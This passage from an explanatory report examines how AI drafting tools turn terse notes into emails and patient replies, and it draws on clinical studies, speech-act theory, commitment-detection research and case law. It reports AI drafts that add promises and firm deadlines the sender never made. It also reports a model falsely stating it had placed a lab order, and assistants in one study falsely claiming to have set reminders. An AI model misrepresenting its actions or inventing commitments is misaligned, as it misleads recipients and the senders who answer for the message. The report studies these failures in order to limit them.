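Doctors disagreed about the added warmth. One in San Diego said the empathetic tone "makes me feel better sending it", while another found the messages "too nice and wordy". At Stanford, tone was the most common subject of written comments, with 14 negative and 10 positive. Eight comments on length were negative and one was positive. One clinician said the draft reply to a refill request was almost a whole letter, when the normal answer is "Yes, I will send!"

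### Drafts compared with clinicians' own replies

These examples show what a few doctors changed. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing drafts would need by comparing them with replies that clinicians had written themselves. A judge model looked for matching content and calculated two figures:

- precision = matched content in the draft / all content in the draft
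- recall = matched content in the clinician's reply / all content in the clinician's reply

Precision is like a support rate measured against the clinician's own reply instead of the notes. This makes it a closer measure of drift from the sender's intent, because the reply shows what one clinician chose to say.

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing the kinds of content clinicians include, had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43 on 100 partly synthetic messages. To end up with their own reply, a clinician would therefore have to delete about four-fifths of the draft and write more than half of the reply themselves.

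A colleague's reply did no better than the model's draft. When three clinicians answered the same 40 messages, using one clinician's reply as a draft for another gave a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.25. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from clinicians wanting to say different things, not from errors. Without some input from the sender, even a model that wrote like an excellent doctor would often write a reply that didn't say what the sender wanted.

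The kinds of content also differed. The figures below show how many replies contained each kind. Three small models wrote the drafts using a simple prompt.

| Content | Clinicians' replies | Models' drafts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |

Clinicians often asked for missing information, but these models almost always gave an assessment or a plan without it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a press release about the study, gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while a doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. The problem is at least partly correctable, since describing the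 expected content in the prompt raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms from 2% to 26%.

Seegmiller and colleagues combine precision and recall into one score and conclude that the best models would cut clinicians' edits by 25–26%, compared with 24% for a reply written by another clinician. These figures don't measure time saved. Deleting four-fifths of a draft is extra work, since a clinician who starts from a blank page has nothing to delete.

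Nobody in the study edited a draft for a real patient, because the hospital system did not allow the models to be used on live messages. The press release nonetheless reads as if the portal's AI was already drafting replies for doctors to correct. The study therefore can't show that correcting drafts takes longer than writing replies from scratch. Tim Burdick, a doctor and co-author, guesses in the release that a draft would help substantially only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of it. He also says that colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

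### Errors that doctors sent

Heavy editing might suggest that doctors read drafts closely enough to catch mistakes. Biro and colleagues tested this in a 2025 simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained errors:

- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
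- a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one addressed all four errors. Medical Economics adds that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Ninety percent of the doctors said they trusted the drafts.

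Some doctors also missed errors in drafts they edited. For each faulty draft, at least 65% of the doctors left the error in, but no more than 45% sent the draft unchanged. At least 20%, or four doctors, must therefore have edited the draft and still missed the error.

The simulation can't show how often real drafts contain serious errors, because the researchers chose how many of the drafts had them. In another simulation, which Hu and colleagues summarise, about 7% of GPT-4's replies to 100 invented cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. Doctors may be more careful with real patients, but Biro and colleagues had specifically asked them to review the drafts, and a busy doctor gets no such reminder. The researchers suggest that a run of good drafts may have made the doctors less watchful. If so, better models could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

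At least two of the errors also involved missing an emergency, which a doctor can catch only by rethinking the case. An invented vendor in the email to Dana should be easier to spot, because the sender knows whose data failed and only has to notice the wrong word. But people may rely on drafts most when they are least familiar with the subject. One San Diego doctor reported using them mainly when covering for colleagues, whose patients were less familiar.

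### What edits show about intent

Drafting tools can record edits automatically, but the edit rate is an imperfect measure of how well drafts match what senders mean. A sender may leave a sentence unedited because they endorse it, because fixing it isn't worth the effort, or because they haven't read it.

The surrounding edits sometimes help to tell these apart. The San Diego doctor who kept the wish for safe travels to Thailand had rewritten several sentences just before it, so the doctor had probably read the wish and was content to send it. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, a doctor who sent a dangerous draft unchanged had presumably skimmed it or misjudged the case, though an edit log would show no change to either the draft or the wish.

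An edit doesn't necessarily mean that the draft was wrong, since one doctor may delete a sentence that another would keep. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (2024), 16 primary care doctors judged whether replies were usable as drafts, and their agreement was 0.012, barely above chance. Agreement was low for replies written by people as well as for GPT-4's.

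The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. In the Dutch study, a draft for a patient recommended waiting three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample, while the clinician recommended four. A measure of shared wording would give this one-word change less weight than a new greeting. In the email to Dana, restoring "maybe" before "by Friday" would also be a one-word edit, and it would remove the most consequential error.

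The drafts could have influenced more replies than the low rate of use suggests, because a doctor can read a draft, click "start blank reply" and write much the same thing. In the cancer simulation, doctors' replies were longer and more alike when they wrote with AI help than when they wrote alone. The doctors had approved every word, but they might not have included all of the content without the draft.

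By default, San Diego's software added a statement that the doctor had reviewed and edited the text, and the Colorado system added similar wording. Both systems did this before the doctor had changed anything, so if a doctor sent the draft untouched, the claim that they had edited it would be another unsupported addition.

These problems are likely to be worse in ordinary email, where a sender may have no professional duty to check each message and can reply in seconds. Developers can still use edit logs to find the additions that senders often remove, and they have good reason to stop the model from making those. But they can't conclude from the logs that senders meant the additions they left in.

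## Commitments the sender did not make

Promises are among the riskiest additions for a sender to overlook, because the recipient will expect the sender to keep them. Dana might read "by Friday" and schedule a meeting for Monday, when the sender only thought Friday was possible.

### What makes a sentence a promise

Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, tried to list everything that must hold for someone to make a promise. Apart from general requirements, such as a shared language, a sincere promise has five conditions:

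- The speaker describes a future act of their own.
- The hearer would like the speaker to do it, and the speaker believes this.
- It isn't already obvious to both of them that the speaker will do it anyway.
- The speaker intends to do it.
- The speaker intends the words to place them under an obligation to do it.

Searle called the last condition the essential one. A person who promises insincerely lacks the intention that the fourth condition requires, but still takes responsibility for having it.

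Dana can judge the first three from the words and the situation, and will normally infer the obligation from the wording.

| Condition | "maybe Friday" | "I will send you the finished report by Friday" | "will keep you posted" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future act by the sender | Unclear, since it gives only a day | Yes | Yes |
| Dana wants it | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Not already obvious | Yes | Yes | Probably |
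| Undertakes an obligation | No | Yes | Yes, but a vague one |

The note is a forecast, and the model turned it into a promise without using the word. The promise may also cover something outside the sender's control. Searle points out that people can't promise that someone else will do something, only that they will see that the person does it. If the report can't be finished until somebody else corrects the data, "I will send you" leaves out the possibility of delay that "maybe Friday" allowed for.

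The third condition can also affect what Dana infers. In Searle's example, a happily married man who promises his wife that he will not desert her next week will probably worry her. Similarly, an offer to keep Dana posted could suggest that the delay might get worse, which the sender may not want to imply.

On Searle's account, a sender who skimmed the draft and missed the closing words has not promised Dana any updates, because the sender did not intend to take on an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes promissory obligations as voluntary. But Dana sees only the email. Searle's example is Mr Pickwick, who did not promise to marry a woman, because he had no such intention. In Dickens's novel, she sues him anyway and the jury awards her £750. Like the jury's verdict, the label "implied commitment" depends on what a reader would take from the words.

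### Why fact-checkers miss promises

Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* explains the difference between statements and promises with two identical shopping lists. A man shops from a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If the detective wrote "bacon" and the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct the list. The shopper can't fix the same mistake by changing his list, because he was supposed to make his purchases match it.

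A statement should match the facts, while a promise requires the sender to act. If the email to Dana wrongly says there was a problem with the vendor's data, the sender can correct it. If the email promises a report by Friday and the sender doesn't deliver one, correcting the email won't fix that.

A fact-checking tool such as Claimify may discard a promise before scoring it. If the tool instead treats the promise as a prediction, it checks only whether the prediction came true. Suppose the expanded note promises Dana the report by Friday, and the sender happens to finish it on Thursday. The prediction would be correct even though the sender never authorised the promise.

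The solution is to ask whether the notes commit the sender to what the expanded text promises. "The sender will keep Dana posted" is neither true nor false yet, but the claim that the notes commit the sender to doing so is already false. The question also has to allow for degrees because, as Searle points out, commitments vary in strength. "I'll try to get it to you by Friday" commits the sender to trying, and would be much closer to the note.

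### Detecting commitments in email

Researchers worked on detecting promises in email long before language models were writing emails, to help people remember what they had agreed to do. Microsoft's *Email overload* mentions that the company's Cortana assistant included such a detector.

*Learning to Classify Email into "Speech Acts"* (Cohen, Carvalho and Mitchell, 2004) sorted 1,357 work-related emails by what the sender was doing, such as requesting, proposing, delivering or committing. A "commit" message committed the sender to future action or confirmed an earlier plan. Two annotators agreed fairly well on which messages these were (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the software's best F1 score for commitments, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.47. Pairs of words helped the software more than single words, because "I will" often signals a commitment and "will you"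 a request.

Fifteen years later, *Domain Adaptation for Commitment Detection in Email* (Azarbonyad, Sim and White, 2019) examined single sentences from the email archives of two defunct companies, the energy firm Enron and the technology firm Avocado. Annotators saw each sentence highlighted in its email and decided whether it contained a specific action that the sender still had to complete. They found 3,337 commitments in 65,398 Enron sentences, or about 5%. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers had picked 4,000 of those sentences as likely commitments. The strongest cues included "I will", "let you know" and "call you".

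A simple classifier did well on email from the company it had learned from and worse on email from the other.

| Tested on | Trained on the same company (F1) | Trained on the other company (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enron | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Avocado | 0.81 | 0.76 |

(The paper also reports much larger drops in AUC, a measure of how well the classifier ranks sentences, but those figures are hard to reconcile with its precision and recall.)

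Cohen and colleagues had found no consistent loss when they moved classifiers between two groups of users, but both groups were student teams on the same management course. Azarbonyad and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy with a more complex model, which needed some labelled examples from the new company. Stojanov, Awadallah and colleagues point out in *On Domain Transfer When Predicting Intent in Text* that privacy rules often prevent researchers from reading and labelling private email, so such examples can be hard to get. AI-written drafts are another new domain, so a detector trained on people's emails would need testing on drafts before anyone relied on its counts.

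### Counting the commitments a draft adds

A commitment detector could measure drift if researchers ran it on both the notes and the draft. They would list the commitments in each, match them up, and calculate:

- added commitments = those in the draft that the notes and agreed context don't license
- lost commitments = those in the notes that are missing from the draft

The email to Dana commits the sender to sending the report by Friday and to keeping Dana posted. The notes don't fully support either commitment, so a strict count of added commitments is two. A lenient count would be one, because "maybe Friday" in the notes partly supports the first.

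Comparing the lists of commitments catches substitutions that comparing the totals misses. If the notes promise a customer a phone call and the draft promises a refund instead, each has one commitment, so the totals match. The lists show that one commitment was lost and another added, and the added one could be expensive.

The count also depends on the unit being labeled. Both of Dana's commitments are in the same sentence, so a method that labels whole messages, like that of Cohen and colleagues, or one that labels sentences would count them as one. Counting both requires a method that picks out each promised action.

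The classifiers are also less suited to notes than to ordinary emails, because they rely heavily on phrases such as "I will", which people tend to leave out of notes. If someone types "call her Weds" and the model writes "I will call you on Wednesday", a classifier might find the commitment in the draft but miss it in the notes. The draft would then appear to have added a promise that the sender had asked for. It would be safer to have people label the notes by hand, which is practical because notes are short, or to have the senders list their own commitments before seeing a draft.

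### What direct evidence exists

No one seems to have published a count of the appointments, tests, refunds or follow-ups that AI-drafted messages promise without the sender's authority. The closest study, *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), counts promises that AI assistants make on their own behalf, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that has no reminder tool and won't run again until the user writes.

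Tang and colleagues gave assistants 293 requests that called for later action, such as a reminder to pay rent. Without tools, four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters made promises they could not keep in 37.2% of their responses. In another 8.7%, they falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder. The judge model that produced these figures tended to flag too much, but by the researchers' most cautious estimate the combined rate is still at least 31.5%. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, was only 4.4%, though it was also the judge.

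That low rate offers little reassurance about drafting. GPT-6.1 Sol usually declined or asked a question when it couldn't do what the user wanted. But an email to Dana is written in the sender's voice, and the sender can send reports and updates, so a model that is careful about its own abilities may still promise them. Tang and colleagues excluded drafted emails from their definition because any commitment in them would belong to the user.

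Their detector could still be adapted for drafts. It is a prompted language model that lists each promised action, who will do it and when. On a sample that people had also labelled, 94% of the responses it flagged contained a commitment, but it missed about three in ten of the responses that had one. It would therefore probably undercount added promises.

For drafted messages themselves, there are only individual examples. One is the San Diego draft that offered a prescription and promised a records review. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) reports another. A patient described symptoms of a bladder infection, and a model given only that message recommended a urine test and added, "I have placed an order for this", although no order existed. The model had been trained on nearly 500,000 real exchanges, in which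 clinicians could place an order and then mention it, so it reproduced their wording without being able to place orders.

Four doctors rated 70 replies to ten such messages, and this reply came third. Liu and colleagues report no hallucinations in the generated replies. Perhaps the reviewers assumed that the doctor would place the order before sending the reply. But a doctor who overlooked the sentence would send the patient to a laboratory with no record of the test.

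The sentence isn't strictly a promise, because nobody can promise to have done something already. The annotators in the Enron study would have excluded it for the same reason. But it still leaves the doctor with a task, so a count of the commitments drafting tools add should include claims of completed actions as a separate category.

### Why senders answer for what they send

English courts usually interpret a sender's words and conduct as a reasonable person in the recipient's position would understand them. The classic authority is *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a dispute over a sale of oats. One of the judges explained that people who behave as if they agree to the other side's terms are bound as though they had meant to agree. Otherwise, nobody could rely on an agreement without knowing the other person's private thoughts.

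People are normally bound by what they sign, even if they haven't read it. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, and the court held her to it. Text added by software can also be binding. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), a solicitor's email program automatically added a footer with the solicitor's name, and the court accepted it as a signature on an agreement to sell land. Neither case involved a language model, but the same reasoning would apply to a draft written by one, because the recipient can't tell which words the sender typed.

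A contract generally requires something in exchange and an intention to create legal relations. The email to Dana is between colleagues, so it almost certainly doesn't create one, but a supplier's email promising a customer delivery by Friday might. Recipients also can't hold a sender to an offer they must have realised was a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller quoted a price for hare skins per pound instead of per piece, and the buyer could not enforce it. That exception is unlikely to cover most promises a model adds, because they look like something the sender would say.

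The best-known case about a company's chatbot concerns wrong information rather than a contract. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount within days. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

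In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

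The decision carries limited weight. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and decided this one on written evidence, with no lawyer on either side. Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis in an email to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, treats the decision as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. It may not have gone beyond that law at all, because Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked.

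Someone who approves a draft is in a weaker position than a company with a public chatbot, because they had the chance to read the message before it went out. As far as the decision shows, no employee saw the chatbot's answer before Moffatt did, and the airline was still liable. The sender of a draft also knows better than anyone whether Friday is realistic. They may still miss the promise, since doctors in the simulation missed most of the errors even when they had been asked to review the drafts. But a recipient or a court will normally assume that the sender read the message. A doctor would find it even harder to disown a reply from the San Diego system, which told patients that the doctor had reviewed and edited the text.

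## Tested ways to limit additions

A drafting tool will have less to invent if the writer gives it more information, or if it leaves gaps for the writer to fill. Researchers have tested several ways of getting more information from the writer, but they mostly measured speed, effort and satisfaction. None of the three main studies counted additions. Leaving gaps is still largely a proposal.

Miura, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that asks the writer questions before drafting (*Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*). Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) let people answer an email one sentence at a time (*Content-Driven Local Response*). Yao, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a tool that learns a writer's preferences (*PersonaMail*).

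| Study | Participants | Comparison | Outcomes measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miura and colleagues | 12 writers and 18 outside raters, plus 8 people in a field trial | Prompting a model, or writing without AI | Characters per second, effort, control, rated quality |
| Zindulka and colleagues | 126 | Generating the whole reply, or writing without AI | Time, length, control, use of details from a briefing |
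| Yao and colleagues | 16 | Gemini's chat with Gmail | Time, effort, writers' own ratings of quality |

Zindulka and colleagues came closest to measuring drift, because they told participants what each reply should convey.

### Asking before writing

Miura and colleagues' tool, ResQ, uses GPT-4o to turn an incoming email into a short list of multiple-choice questions. For example, if a manager asks someone to look after the company's fixed assets, the questions might be whether they accept and whether the annual inventory check would be a problem. The user picks answers or writes their own, and GPT-4o drafts a reply from those answers.

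The 12 participants, all writing in Japanese, answered six emails with ResQ, six by prompting a model and six unaided. They found that ResQ took less effort and was more satisfying than either alternative, but they felt less like the author of the reply and less in control of its content. Outside raters gave replies written with either kind of AI help an average of about 5.7 out of 7, and those written without it 4.9.

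ResQ also scored highest on efficiency, which Miura and colleagues defined as the number of characters in the finished reply per second. A tool that pads its drafts will score well on this measure, so the result doesn't show that people finished sooner.

In the five-day field trial, the researchers didn't read participants' emails, to protect their privacy, so they couldn't check for additions. The interviews suggest that there were some and that people liked them. One participant was glad of the apologies, the thanks and the "additional words of consideration for the other person". Another sometimes couldn't remember an email exchange when their professor asked about it, and someone in that position may also forget what they promised.

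If Dana had asked why the report was late and when it would arrive, ResQ's questions would probably have covered both points. But multiple-choice questions can also remove a sender's uncertainty. In ResQ's prompt, the sample question about attending an event offers only "Yes" and "No", and the prompt forbids an "other" option because users can type their own answer. A sender who means "maybe Friday" but clicks "Friday" has dropped the "maybe" before the model starts writing the reply.

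ResQ also only works when there is an incoming email to base its questions on. *In With the Old* (2026) describes a design for legal forms that starts from the user's own text. The model compares the text with the form's requirements, prompts the user for whatever is missing and then redrafts the text.

### Working sentence by sentence

In Zindulka and colleagues' app, people tap a sentence in the incoming email and either type a response or choose from six suggestions: two that accept, two that decline and two that are neutral. They can then have the model combine their responses into a full email. The app used Llama 3 8B, which is far weaker than current models.

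Each participant answered nine emails, three with each method. Before answering each one, they read a briefing, which might say, for example, that they were unavailable on the date of a school reunion. The model was not given the briefing, just as a model expanding notes may have only the notes and not what the writer intended.

| Average per reply | Without AI | Sentence by sentence | Whole reply generated |
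| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 3.20 minutes | 2.95 minutes | 2.03 minutes |
| Length | 303 characters | 483 characters | 536 characters |
| Share missing a key detail | 13% | 23% | 18% |

Replies written sentence by sentence were shorter than replies generated whole, but more of them missed a key detail from the briefing. One reason may be that the app made it easy to accept a suggested answer without writing one. People used a suggestion for 83% of the sentences they responded to, and most of those suggestions had appeared before they typed anything.

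Whether the writer gave the model any input mattered more than which version of the tool they used. In 83 replies, the model had only the incoming email, and 49% of these missed a key detail. The study's figures imply a rate of about 17% for the other AI-assisted replies, not much higher than for unaided ones. But writers chose whether to give input, and those who gave none because they were in a hurry may also have checked their replies less. The researchers thought most of the faulty replies would have been believable, which made them hard to spot.

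Zindulka and colleagues did not examine what the extra 180 to 230 characters contained. Greetings and sign-offs can explain only a little of the increase, because most of the unaided replies already had both.

### Learning the writer's preferences

Before building PersonaMail, Yao and colleagues watched eight people write difficult emails with existing tools. Some gave brief instructions with a single label, such as "polite" or "casual", then found that it hadn't conveyed what they meant. Yao and colleagues call this group "vague intent describers", though they name only two of the eight as examples. Others wrote long prompts but still left out important context. One called the recipient a "best friend" without explaining the history of the friendship. Longer notes can therefore convey more of the writer's intent and still leave some of it out.

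In PersonaMail, writers answer questions about matters such as familiarity, differences in status and the feelings they want to evoke or avoid. They can save their answers for similar emails, and the tool also learns from their edits. One preference it recorded was "don't be too humble".

In the evaluation, 16 people wrote one email with Gemini and Gmail, then three with PersonaMail. They rated PersonaMail's first draft 5.81 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.31 for Gemini's. Giving instructions took 10 minutes 21 seconds the first time they used PersonaMail, compared with 6 minutes 2 seconds with Gemini. When they reused saved answers for the later emails, the whole task took 42% less time than with Gemini.

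The design of these comparisons favours PersonaMail. Everyone used Gemini first and only once, while the later PersonaMail emails were deliberately similar to the one before. The writers also rated their own emails and knew which tool they had used.

PersonaMail's first drafts may have been better only because the instructions were longer, averaging 172 words with PersonaMail and 112 with Gemini. PersonaMail's questions are also mostly about tone and relationships. For the email to Dana, they could settle how fully to apologise, but probably not whether a vendor was at fault.

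Some of its options could even encourage writers to invent details. In Yao and colleagues' example of cancelling dinner with a senior colleague, the excuses offered include "Unavoidable circumstance" and "Personal emergency, brief". Someone who picks the second for its tone could claim an emergency that never happened. Writers may also check less as they get used to the tool. One participant answered the questions very carefully the first time, only verified the answers the second time, and increasingly trusted the system by the third.

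### Telling the model to add nothing

Telling the model not to add anything takes the writer almost no effort, but there is little evidence that it works for expansion. When Zindulka and colleagues had the model generate whole replies, their prompt told it not to make up anything the user hadn't mentioned. The replies were still 77% longer than unaided ones, and nobody checked whether they followed the instruction.

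Evidence from other tasks is discouraging. Belem and colleagues found that instructions reduced changes in certainty only modestly. In the essay study by Abdulhai and colleagues, a model told to fix only grammar reversed a student's comparison. Kochelka and colleagues found that telling models to rely on data even if it seemed implausible hardly helped when the prompt was already strict.

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) includes a much stricter prompt for lengthening maths problems and other questions without changing their meaning. The prompt bans new facts, numbers, examples and caveats, and allows little beyond rewording, repetition and connecting phrases. With the notes for Dana, it would produce an email that says the same four things several times. It also allows mild padding such as "clearly", which could make a hesitant claim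 sound firmer.

### Placeholders and marked additions

A placeholder lets the model mark a missing detail instead of guessing it. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models rewrote patients' own accounts as clinical case descriptions, and 34% of the rewrites stated an age in years that the patient hadn't given. Each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer to a medical question about the case by one percentage point. Rewriting still raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points in the 11 models that could do the rewriting. Writing "[age?]" where the age was missing might have kept that benefit without the invented ages.

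For the notes to Dana, a draft with a placeholder might read:

> Hi Dana, the report is running late because of a problem with the data. I'm sorry about the delay. I hope to send it on [Friday?].

This draft has 26 words, about half as many as the original email. It adds nothing unsupported and keeps all four notes at their original strength. The brackets draw the sender's attention to the detail most likely to cause trouble. If the sender deletes them without thinking, "I hope" still keeps the sentence tentative.

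Dana probably knows which report is meant and doesn't need to know whose data failed, so the draft has no placeholders for those details. A tool that added a placeholder for every missing detail would be tiresome. It makes more sense to use placeholders only for what the recipient needs and leave optional details out.

*CoWriter* (2026) proposes something similar for longer documents. The model marks specific gaps in an outline as "[TBD]" and checks that the source material supports each section before drafting it. These are still designs, and a test for email would need to show whether people fill in placeholders accurately, delete them carelessly or send them by mistake.

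A tool could instead write the full email and mark the unsupported parts for review. Marking whole sentences would not help with the email to Dana, because all three of its sentences contain something unsupported. The tool would need to mark words such as "vendor's" and "by Friday". It would have to detect them first, and judge models often miss plausible additions. A sender may then assume that an unmarked phrase has been checked.

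Senders may also ignore the marks. Zindulka and colleagues' app highlighted the changes it made when it improved a draft. People accepted an improved version for 274 of the 287 emails for which they requested one, and 84% of the time they made no further edits to the last version they accepted before sending it. The highlights covered every change, including corrected spelling, so this doesn't test warnings about unsupported claims. But it gives little reason to think that highlighting alone will make people edit.

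### What stricter drafting costs

Drafts with stricter limits on additions leave more work for the writer and may not save time. In a study by Zindulka and colleagues, participants saved more than a minute per email over typing when they generated whole replies, but no significant time when they worked sentence by sentence. Whole replies were the favourite method of 49% of participants, while 44% preferred working sentence by sentence and 4% preferred no AI.

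*MAM-AI* (2026) measured a related trade-off in a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. After the developers changed the prompt to stop the system from deflecting questions, failures due to refusals fell from 27 to 7 with the Gemma 4 model, but failures due to unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55. A stricter drafting tool would do the reverse, leaving more blanks but adding fewer unsupported details.

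A sender who had to answer five questions about a seven-word note would be better off writing the email themselves. Questions are worth asking when a wrong guess about something like a deadline, a promise or who was at fault would cause serious problems.

### Should people use models to write at all?

Grunewald (2026) takes a stronger position in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*, arguing that people should do the writing themselves even if they would give the model very detailed bullets and edit the result.

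- Writing is part of thinking. Someone struggling with a transition may realise that two points don't belong together, whereas a model given the same outline will simply join them.
- Models write prose that is vague and subtly wrong in ways that are hard to notice.
- Readers expect a text to represent its writer's considered thoughts, so sending them unlabelled AI prose is rude and misleading.

To illustrate the second reason, Grunewald had Claude Fable 5 write a paragraph about smuggling AI chips, a subject he has researched. The model called the chips "compact", but he points out that smugglers usually move whole servers, which are not compact. He doubts that he would have caught most of the paragraph's problems without knowing the subject well.

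That example used a one-line instruction, so it is weak evidence about detailed bullets. For those, he cites his experience of having Claude summarise meetings, where it still introduced errors despite having the full transcript and examples of his own summaries. The experiment with peer reviews is better evidence for his view, since most of the expanded sentences went beyond the reviewer's criticisms.

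The argument that writing helps people think is harder to address with a better tool. Placeholders and questions can recover what a writer has already decided, but writers may not know some of what they mean until they try to put it into words. A reviewer who expands "baselines??" with a model may never work out what was wrong with the baselines. ResQ's questions make people decide things, but one participant said they had barely thought about the recipient because they were only selecting options.

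The best objection to writing by hand is that it is much harder for some people than for others. *How to write competitive proposals and job applications* (2025), whose authors all have a first language other than English, describes writing a proposal in English as a "double challenge". Even so, it recommends using models to improve one's own text rather than to generate text from scratch. Grunewald also allows this if a person accepts or rejects each edit. He suggests that second-language writers could write in their own language and have a model translate, preferably with disclosure. That would limit drift, because a finished text leaves the model much less to fill in than notes do. But it doesn't help people who find formal writing hard in any language, and ResQ's participants valued its polite phrasing even though they were writing in Japanese.

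Grunewald doesn't discuss disabled writers. Someone with dyslexia may put much of their effort into spelling and word order, and a tool could help with those while leaving the thinking to them. Zindulka and colleagues mention LaMPost, an email tool for adults with dyslexia that rewrites passages the user selects. In their own study, generating whole replies cut average keystrokes from 322 to 147, which could matter a lot to someone who finds typing painful, although they didn't recruit participants with disabilities. Dictation and light editing, both of which Grunewald accepts, would meet some of these needs. They won't be enough for someone who can list what they want to say but struggles to turn it into sentences.

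In a footnote, he also exempts short, formulaic emails from his objection if the sender lightly edits the AI draft. The email to Dana arguably qualifies, since the sender knew what to say before opening the tool. But even a routine message can contain a deadline, so the sender has to put back the "maybe" when editing.
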